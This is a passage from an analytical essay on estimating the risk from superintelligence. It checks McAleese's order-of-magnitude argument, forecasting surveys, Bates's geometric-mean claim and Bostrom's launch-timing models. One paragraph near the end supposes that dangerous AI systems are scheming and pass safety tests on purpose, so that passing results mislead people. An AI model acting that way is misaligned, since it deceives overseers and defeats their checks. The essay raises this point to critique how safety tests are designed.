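He takes the size of those dangers from Ord's *The Precipice*, which estimates the probability that each will cause an existential catastrophe in a century. The estimate is about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together, and 1 in a million for asteroids alone. It is about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. These state risks add up to 0.32% a century, or roughly 0.003% a year. If a year of research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, that reduction is about 330 times the state risk from waiting a year.

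His argument holds for these dangers, because even if his estimate of the starting risk were wrong by a factor of ten, the gain would still be 33 times the loss.

McAleese points out that the strongest reason to hurry comes from other new technologies, which carry step risks of their own. Ord puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. If these are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (29/30)² × (49/50), or 8.4%. That averages 0.084% a year, 28 times the state risks.

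The table uses McAleese's assumption that researchers need 50 years to reduce the risk from AI to about zero. The last two columns show the gain from a year's research divided by the loss from a year's exposure.

| Starting risk | Fall in AI risk per year | Gain relative to state risks | Gain relative to other step risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 330 | 12 |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 33 | 1.2 |
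| 0.5% | 0.01 points | 3.3 | 0.12 |

The gain exceeds the state risks at all three starting risks, but it exceeds the other step risks only if the starting risk is above about 4% (0.084% × 50 = 4.2%). An estimate of 50% that is ten times too high still gives the right answer, because the true risk of 5% is just above that threshold. An estimate of 5% could give the wrong answer if it is even slightly too high.

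Dangerous technologies also won't arrive at an even pace, so the risk in a given year could differ a lot from the average of 0.084%. If half of the 8.4% fell within one decade, the risk during that decade would average 0.42% a year, and a year of alignment work would lower risk by more than that only if the starting risk were above 21%. McAleese acknowledges that nobody knows how these risks will change over the century.

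He also makes a comparison that an order-of-magnitude estimate can't settle. He puts the total risk from AI this century at 10% and the total from other step risks at 8%, and calls them approximately equal. He then says that hurrying might reduce total risk if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI, and that delay would reduce it if they are relatively safe. His advice therefore depends on which of two nearly equal numbers is larger, but Ord allowed for each of his estimates to be off by a factor of three.

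### How errors multiply

If the risk falls in a straight line, the yearly reduction is the starting risk divided by the number of years needed to solve the problem. McAleese accepts an order-of-magnitude estimate for both. This table shows the yearly reduction relative to the other step risks when the solution time is also a tenth of his estimate or ten times it.

| Starting risk | Solved in 5 years | Solved in 50 years | Solved in 500 years |
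|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

The largest ratio in the table is 10,000 times the smallest. If errors in McAleese's 50% and 50 years each make the gain ten times too large, the true gain is a hundred times smaller than he calculated, and the other technologies matter about eight times as much as another year of alignment work.

A rough comparison is reliable if the ratio between the two sides is larger than all the possible errors multiplied together. If the starting risk could be off by a factor of ten, the solution time by another factor of ten, and the other dangers by Ord's factor of three, the combined error could be a factor of 300. McAleese's ratio of 330 for state risks is just large enough, but his ratio of 12 for other step risks is far too small.

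The worst case, a starting risk of 5% and a solution time of 500 years, is fairly unlikely. Both numbers depend on how hard alignment is, so errors in the two estimates tend to cancel out. The worst case would mean that people have almost solved the problem but need another 500 years to finish. If alignment is easy, 5% and five years is a more natural pair, and it gives the same one percentage point a year as McAleese's 50% and 50 years. If alignment is very hard, 95% and 500 years gives 0.19 percentage points a year, which is still about twice the average for other step risks.

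If the starting risk for a launch in October 2026 is between 30% and 90% and the solution time is 50 years, research lowers the risk by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year. That is 7 to 21 times the average for other step risks. If the solution time is 500 years, it is 0.7 to 2.1 times the average. For anyone who accepts the 30% to 90% range, the exact starting risk matters less than how fast research reduces it.

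The estimate of 0.003% for state risks may also be less reliable than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetic mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the result is suspect. They apply this reasoning to the calculations showing that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would almost certainly not destroy the world.

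If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate of state risks is flawed, and that the true risk would then be 0.1% a year (both numbers are invented). The total state risk is 0.9 × 0.003% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 0.013% a year, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the chance of a mistake. This makes no practical difference to someone who starts at a 50% risk of catastrophe, because research lowers that risk by one point a year, about 80 times the state risk. But for someone who starts at 0.5%, research lowers the risk by only 0.01 points a year, so waiting would now increase total risk.

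### Near certainty

A factor of ten is a strange margin of error for a high probability, because it allows anything from 5% to 100% if the estimate is 50%. Risks of 50% and 95% differ by less than a factor of two, so by McAleese's standard they are practically the same estimate. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second (odds of 1:1 and 1:19).

The difference hardly affects McAleese's comparison, because a higher starting risk only makes research more valuable. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how much evidence or alignment work would make a launch reasonable. An order-of-magnitude scale separates small probabilities but groups everything between 10% and 100% into a single step, and most of the disagreement about superintelligence is within that range.

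Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of the odds:

$$L(p) = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Risk | Odds of catastrophe | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −2.30 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1.28 |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 2.30 |

On a log-odds scale, 95% is as far from 50% as 5% is. For small risks, log-odds are almost the same as orders of magnitude, since going from 5% to 0.5% divides the risk by ten and the odds by 10.5. Log-odds therefore work for asteroid risk as well as for AI risk.

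Log-odds are also the natural scale for evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the log-odds by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a launch would end in catastrophe divided by its probability if the launch would go well. Suppose a safety test is half as likely to give a good result if a launch would end in catastrophe as if it would go well. A good result then subtracts 0.30 from anyone's log-odds, which lowers a risk of 95% to 90%, one of 50% to 33%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. In percentage points, the person who started at 50% seems to have learned far more than the other two, although all three gave the result the same weight.

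Ordinary probabilities are usually better than log-odds for deciding what to do. Lowering the risk from 50% to 49% prevents as many catastrophes on average as lowering it from 2% to 1%, but the second change is about 18 times as large in log-odds. Someone who allocated money by log-odds would spend far too much on risks that were already small. A third measure, the proportional change in the chance of success, is useful for choosing a launch date, because the dangers of waiting remove a fraction of that chance. Lowering a 95% risk by one percentage point raises the chance of success by a fifth, from 5% to 6%, while lowering a 50% risk by one point raises it by only a fiftieth.

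### Whether people's estimates are that accurate

McAleese's argument requires an estimate to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Nobody can check the accuracy of such an estimate for superintelligence, but researchers can check whether people answer consistently when the question changes slightly.

Some evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about long-term threats to humanity. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

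The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, an eightfold difference. Both figures allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, so they aren't estimates of p0. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other. The groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their records don't help much in choosing between the two forecasts.

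The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. It then asked them to answer by filling in X in "1 in X".

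| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The change in wording altered the answers by nearly six orders of magnitude, far more than the margin McAleese allows. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show that the low answers are the honest ones or that percentages inflate everything. In the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suspected that the examples had pulled people towards tiny numbers. Another blamed the format, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and other unlikely events, but see percentages used for things like elections. They agreed on an experiment that could separate the two causes, in which one group would see the rare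 examples as percentages and the other would see more common events, such as a 1 in 6 roll of a die, in the "1 in X" format.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a reader replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. If the format changed experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, their 3% estimate for AI would become about 1 in 330,000.

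Estimates of small probabilities seem to be especially unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT forecasting tournament, shows that even practised forecasters differed widely. Among those who gave AI extinction a probability above zero, the geometric mean was 0.0055% a year, which accumulates to about 0.4% by 2100. At the 5th percentile, the figure was 0.0000012% a year, or roughly 1 in a million by 2100.

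Imprecision is a greater problem for someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 0.5% than for someone who puts it at 50%. An estimate of 50% can't be too low by more than a factor of two, and whoever gives it has at least rejected the idea that the danger is remote. Someone who says 0.5% may mean only "very unlikely" and could as easily have said 0.001%. The exact figure also matters most to the comparison with other technologies when the estimate is low.

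Better wording can prevent some of these errors. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks as "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because readers may mistake the larger denominator for the larger risk. It recommends giving a number in several forms, such as 5% and 5 out of every 100. For risks below 1%, it suggests frequencies with a common denominator. Ord's figures would then be 333 in 10,000 for engineered pandemics and 10 in 10,000 for nuclear war.

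### Mean and median

When uncertainty about a risk covers several orders of magnitude, the choice between median and mean can change the estimate by more than a factor of ten. Suppose the risk from launching a superintelligence is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 90%. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 20%, and 18 of those 20 percentage points come from the 90% value.

For a single launch, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of the possible risk levels. There is a one in five chance that the risk is 90%, which alone adds 18 percentage points to the mean. The median is the level that the risk is as likely to be above as below. The risk is probably 1% or less, but averaging over all the possibilities gives a launch a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

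*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Alex Bates, 2022) uses this difference to argue that people were overestimating the danger. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the probability of catastrophe, if AGI is built, at about 15%. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that somebody builds AGI and to estimate the probability of each of the six steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The average answers multiply to 18.7%, close to the average of 23.2% when he asked for the overall risk directly.

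Bates then simulated 5,000 sets of answers. For each set, he separately drew a random person's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the six numbers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which he presented as the community's best estimate.

Low answers have this effect because one of them is enough to make the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even a final answer of 100% can't bring the product back up. Bates is right that people tend to overlook this. But if the answers are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means:

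$$E[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_6] = E[X_1]\,E[X_2] \cdots E[X_6]$$

The simulation should therefore leave the arithmetic mean near 18.7%, and the fall to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean instead. If the simulated risks were the real ones and people launched one superintelligence in each of 1,000 separate worlds, we should expect about 187 catastrophes rather than 16.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when common estimates imply that there should be many. If God flipped a coin and created 10 billion civilizations on heads and none besides ours on tails, the average would be 5 billion, but it wouldn't be surprising to see none. We can't tell from the average number of civilizations how likely we are to be alone. But an average of probabilities of catastrophe is itself a probability of catastrophe,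 so the comparison doesn't hold where Bates relies on it.

A geometric mean is easier to justify when several people with similar knowledge estimate the same probability. A commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for such cases, but noted that Ord had objected to it. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, for example, the ordinary mean is 25.5%, whereas the geometric mean of their odds gives 9%. But Bates was combining simulated forecasts, not 42 overall forecasts. Each simulated forecast mixed answers from different people, and possibly nobody would have endorsed the combination.

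Mixing answers also removes any correlation between them. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also expects a misaligned AI to be hard to stop, and the two may well be linked in reality too. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", though he doubts the objection is fatal.

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the six steps vary together. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of having a probability of 80%, and a 10% chance of having a probability of 5%. In one case these probabilities vary independently, and in the other they are either all 80% or all 5%.

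| Result | Steps independent | Steps fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the total risk is below 3% | 47% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 14.5% | 23.6% |
| Geometric mean | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the steps are independent, there are six chances to draw a low number, and nearly half of the results look safe, but if they are correlated there is only one chance. Correlation therefore undermines the claim that the world is more likely than not a low-risk one, and it raises the actual probability of catastrophe. The geometric mean is the same either way, which is another reason not to use it as the risk of a launch.

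Bates says his result is within about an order of magnitude of most people's estimates, so those who were comfortable with that much imprecision needn't change their views. But a difference that large can reverse McAleese's comparison. If alignment takes 50 years to solve, a year of research lowers risk by four and a half times the average yearly danger from other new technologies when the starting risk is 18.7%, but by less than half that danger when it is 1.6%.

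His more useful recommendation is to find out whether the risk is high or low before acting. In the example with five equally likely risks, if a test reliably identified the 90% case and people therefore didn't launch in it, the average risk in the other four cases would be 2.8%.

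## How the starting figure affects the best launch date

On McAleese's figures, another year of alignment work is worth the dangers of waiting if the starting risk is above about 4%, but his comparison doesn't show when to stop waiting. As the risk from a launch falls, each further year of research removes less of it, while people go on dying and other dangers continue, so at some point another year does more harm than good.

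In two simple models of the best launch date, the starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept when they launch.

### If only humanity's survival counts

In 2021 Binder proposed what Bostrom calls a "minimalist" timing model. Suppose other dangers would wipe out humanity at a constant rate of d a year. An aligned superintelligence would end those dangers, and a misaligned one would end humanity. Humanity then survives until year t with probability e^(−dt), and a launch in that year succeeds with probability 1 − P(t). If the risk at launch falls exponentially, the overall chance of success is

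$$W(t) = e^{-dt}\left(1 - p_0\,e^{-rt}\right)$$

Waiting a little longer gains rP, the speed at which the risk is falling, and costs d(1 − P), the speed at which other dangers remove what would have been a success. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, and solving rP = d(1 − P) gives the risk that people should accept:

$$P^* = \frac{d}{d+r}$$

If d is 0.1% a year and r is 10%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1% (P* = 0.001 ÷ 0.101). The wait from a starting risk of p0 is ln(p0/P*) ÷ r, which is 39 years if p0 is 50% and 16 years if it is 5%. For anyone who thinks the risk is already below 1%, the best time to launch is now.

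The starting risk p0 doesn't appear in the formula for P*, so someone who puts it at 50% and someone who puts it at 5% should both launch when the risk falls to 1%. They disagree only about how long that will take. A tenfold difference in p0 moves the date by ln(10) ÷ r, or 23 years in this example.

A tenfold difference in d moves the date by almost as much, so the estimate of other dangers deserves as much care as the estimate of p0. The rate of progress matters even more. If r were 1% instead of 10%, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 9%, which would take 170 years from a starting risk of 50%.

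Binder's model also shows why governments might launch too early. A government that fears destruction in a war might face a 1% annual risk to its own survival, even if humanity as a whole faces only 0.1%. If it cared only about itself, it would launch when the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence was 9%, about nine times the level at which launching would be best for humanity.

### If the lives of people now alive count

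Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people whose birth depends on what we do. On the person-affecting view, the main drawback of waiting is that about 170,000 people die every day. An aligned superintelligence could perhaps cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant death rate m0 of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m1 = 1/1400, and people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch is in year t, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

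$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0\,e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Expected life is longest when the derivative is zero, which simplifies to m1 − m0(1 − P) + rP = 0. Solving for P, and then for the time it takes to get there, gives

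$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

Again, p0 affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept. The formula is nearly the same as Binder's, because m1 is so small that P* is close to m0/(m0 + r). But the yearly risk of waiting is now a 2.5% chance of ordinary death rather than a 0.1% chance of human extinction. Because this rate is 25 times as high, people should accept a much higher risk from launching.

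If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year (r = 0.105), the best time to launch is once the risk is down to about 19% (0.0243 ÷ 0.1304).

| Starting risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 19% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 19% |

At this rate of progress, the wait is at most 16 years, the time the risk takes to fall from 100% to 19%. In this model, people who put today's risk at 50% and people who put it at 95% would choose launch dates only six years apart.

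Very fast and very slow progress on alignment both favour an early launch. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about a year if the risk falls by 99% a year, because the work is soon done. The best wait is 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, and 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. At 1% a year it is best not to wait, because people would die much faster than the launch became safer.

The constant death rate of 2.5% exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, and with 10% yearly progress, the accepted risk would be about 6% instead of 19%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be around ten years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction is smaller for long waits.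 From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would be between 9 and 20 years.

### Where the starting figure is decisive

The starting risk matters most when it decides whether to wait at all. With progress of 10% a year, the boundary is at 19%, and crossing it makes little difference at first, since someone at 25% should wait less than three years. With progress of 1% a year, the boundary is at 69%. Someone who puts the risk at 60% should then launch immediately, while someone who puts it at 95% should wait 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for the second case, but a reader who recalculated it found a misprint, and the formula confirms the reader's 31.4.)

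If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now is better as long as p0 is below 97.1%. Launching now gives people 1,400 × (1 − p0) more years of life on average, and never launching gives them 40. The threshold depends on how much longer people would live after a successful launch, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years to the present 40.

If alignment work makes any steady progress, launching late enough is better than never launching, though this can lead to absurd results. With a starting risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best launch date is 58 years away. By then more than three-quarters of the people now alive would have died, and the risk would still be 93%. In the model, this launch is better than none because it raises average remaining life, counted from today, from 40 years to 52.

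A mistaken estimate of p0 also changes the risk people actually run. Suppose they believe p0 is 50% when it is really 95%. They launch after 9.4 years, thinking the risk is 19% when it is 35%. The table below shows the losses that tenfold errors would cause in the two models, using the same rates of progress as before.

| Believed starting risk | True starting risk | Expected life (best possible) | Humanity's chance of success (best possible) |
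|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 700 years (910) | 89% (95%) |
| 50% | 5% | 1,095 years (1,330) | 96% (97%) |

Underestimating or overestimating the risk would each shorten the expected life of people now alive by about a fifth. But underestimating it reduces humanity's chance of survival about five times as much as overestimating it, because a launch that comes too early can't be undone, while an unnecessary wait adds only a small danger each year. An estimate within a factor of ten may be enough to show that a year of research is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to choose a launch date.

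### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then asks what happens if people care less about years in the distant future. With a discount rate of ρ a year, the accepted risk becomes

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \rho + r}$$

When alignment work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19% to 15%. For someone who starts at 50%, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Most of the benefit of success lies in later centuries, which count for very little after discounting, so people have less reason to gamble the next few decades on it. The effect is much larger when progress is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait from a 50% start is zero without discounting and 29 years with it.

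Life after a successful launch might also be better, which favours launching sooner. If each year were twice as good as a year now, and the discount rate were still 3%, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would fall to 6.7 years and the accepted risk would rise to 25%. But at this rate of progress the accepted risk can't exceed 34%, however good the future is. Once the future is valuable enough, the best launch date depends only on the chance of reaching that future, and improving that chance may still require waiting.

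Most people wouldn't stake their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years. Bostrom represents this caution by making each additional year worth less than the one before. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% becomes 8.4 years. The starting risk now slightly affects the accepted risk, which is 20.6% for someone who starts at 50% and 21.6% for someone who starts at 95%. The person who starts at 95% waits longer, so they have lived more years by launch and have a little less to lose.

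### Pausing once AGI exists

The simple result does not hold when the rate of progress changes abruptly, as it does in Bostrom's schedule of phases. The table shows the case closest to a superintelligence built today, in which AGI is available now. The pauses are Bostrom's, and the risks at launch are calculated from his rates of progress, which drop after 1.3 years from 25% a year to 5%.

| Starting risk | Best pause | Risk at launch |
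|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 38% |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 40% |

Whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, people should now wait equally long and accept very different risks at launch, which is the opposite of the earlier result. This is because, in the simplest version of the formula for P*, the accepted risk rises from about 8% while safety improves by 25% a year to about 32% once improvement slows to 5%. If the risk is between those two levels when the slowdown comes, people should launch at that moment. A rough estimate of the starting risk would then be enough to choose a date. But real progress would probably slow gradually, and different starting risks would then lead to different dates again.

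Bostrom also considers the effect of bringing AGI forward. Suppose it is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the starting risk is 50%. Without any acceleration, the best plan is to launch 1.3 years after AGI arrives, at a risk of 16%. If people could have AGI immediately, it would be better for those now alive to launch 1.3 years from today, at a risk of 26%, because the deaths during ten more years of waiting would be a greater loss to them than the extra ten percentage points of risk. He calls his general approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then take more care over launching it.

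This advice depends on the death rate staying at its present level. If medicine cut the rate to 1/1400 before the launch, the numerator m0 − m1 would be zero, and waiting forever would be best in the simple model. In the fuller model, with AGI available now and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause would be 15 years for a starting risk of 50% and 41 years for 95%.

One reader objected that Bostrom works through eight schedules of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. He replied that advances in either field would justify a longer wait, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and research on ageing has been slow. These are reasons to think the chance is low, but the objection stands, because better medicine could change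 the waiting time by decades and he should give at least a rough probability of it.

### When nobody knows the starting risk

So far the decision-maker has known p0. In Bostrom's most realistic model, AGI has just become available, and the risk of launching it could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's probability of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time.

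The seven values average 50%, and by the first test the average has fallen to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the average falls to 24% if the system passes, because safer systems are more likely to pass, and rises to 64% if it fails. After each test, people decide whether to launch or keep working.

The best plan is therefore to decide when to launch based on evidence as it comes in, rather than to fix a date. If AGI is available now and later progress follows the schedule in the table above, the plan without tests is to launch after 3.9 years whatever the true risk is. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's starting risk was 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. The true starting risk again affects the date, but people don't have to know it in advance.

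| Bostrom's schedule, with AGI available now | Average wait without tests | With tests | Average risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% yearly progress in the later phase | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% yearly progress in the later phase | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the second row, testing raises the average risk, but people are better off because they no longer wait six years to launch systems that were fairly safe from the start. Across all eight schedules, testing improves the outcome by 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

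The assumption that dangerous systems often fail is more doubtful. Suppose the systems with a starting risk of 80% or more are dangerous because they are scheming, and they always pass. A pass on the first test would then *raise* the average risk from 40% to 41%, because the worst systems would be the most likely to pass. Someone who applied Bostrom's rule would think the risk had fallen to 24%. Tests that a scheming system can pass may be worse than no tests if people believe the results.

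### How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it favours launches most people would consider reckless. The reader who found the misprint calculated that, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, which gives an expected life of 774 years. If people waited 40 years instead, the risk would fall to 6%, but expected life would also fall, to about 507 years, because most people now alive would have died.

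The same reader compared a launch that has a 32% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 32% of people and leaves everyone else to live for centuries. The two have equal value in the model, and Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second launch, because the survivors could have descendants, even though most people would find it horrifying.

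Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only that life expectancy rises, which doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

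A more basic objection is that choosing a person-affecting view settles the answer in advance. If only existing people matter and only superintelligence can save them from death, then they should gamble almost everything on it. One critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked extinction for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics but examines it because it may be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever be born. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

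Even a modest concern for future people changes the best launch date considerably, which supports the critic. The reader who compared the two deals also reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their expected life for later generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, while expected life fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years. The risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years. The waits grow this much because expected life changes very little near its maximum, so people can delay the launch by several years and lose almost none of it.

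On a fully impersonal view, ordinary deaths matter very little compared with the loss of all future generations, and only dangers to humanity as a whole are a reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper concluded that even very long delays in technological development can be best if they lower existential risk. The table applies the two rules, assuming progress of 10% a year. Its first row uses Ord's estimates for nuclear war, natural disasters and environmental damage, and the second uses the higher rate from Binder's example.

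| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly rate | Accepted risk | Wait from 5% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, at Ord's rate for state risks | 0.003% | 0.03% | 49 years | 71 years | 77 years |
| Humanity, at Binder's rate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 16 years | 38 years | 44 years |
| People now alive, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | None | 9 years | 15 years |

Raising the starting risk from 50% to 95% delays the best launch date by about six years in every row. Changing the assumptions about whose interests count, or about how dangerous the rest of the world is, can delay it by sixty. Two people who agree on the starting risk can therefore still disagree about the launch date by much more than six years.

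In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. One reader thought a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could be worse, for example if they used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure would be as bad for people as 1,400 years of life would be good, the accepted risk in Bostrom's model halves to about 9%, and the wait from a 50% starting risk grows from 9.4 to 16 years.

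### Nobody chooses the date alone

Even people who share Bostrom's values would want different launch dates, because they have different amounts of life left. With progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, someone with 10 years to live should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the sick and the old have little time to wait and the poor have less to lose. Old people's concern for their grandchildren would favour a later one, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents may roughly cancel this out.

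In practice, nobody can also choose the launch year exactly. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come too early and discredit later pauses, move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or let computers and algorithms improve so much that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. He considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends automatically when competitors catch up, but current leads are only a few months. A government ban could last longer and might never end. An international ban could also prevent some of the military competition, though enforcing it might require dangerous powers.

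As one reader pointed out, several of these are dangers of pauses that fail, so they aren't arguments against a pause that works. They still matter to anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause, because nobody can guarantee that it will succeed. If the best plan is to wait ten years but trying to do so has a high chance of starting a secret race, a shorter pause that competitors would accept might be safer. Bostrom therefore says that his calculations don't support any particular policy by themselves.

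In the basic model, a society that repeated the calculation every year would not keep postponing the launch. After a year of progress, the risk is lower but the risk the society will accept is the same, so the remaining wait is exactly one year shorter. Delay could become permanent for other reasons. For example, Bostrom mentions that whoever is in charge when the date arrives may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades.

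### Whether waiting lowers the risk at all

Every result above assumes that a later launch is safer, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level, so speeding everything up together lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

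That argument concerns state risk. A launch carries transition risk, and for this kind they find that the effect of going faster is ambiguous. If each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of ending in catastrophe, changing its date doesn't change the total risk, and only giving up the experiment would reduce it. In terms of P(t), r is then zero, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

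The two approaches differ over how researchers can learn to align a superintelligence. If they can learn this while AI capabilities stand still, waiting reduces the risk, as Binder and Bostrom assume. If they can learn it only by building more advanced systems, slowing everything down equally does not reduce it. The truth is probably in between, so it matters what a delay would slow.

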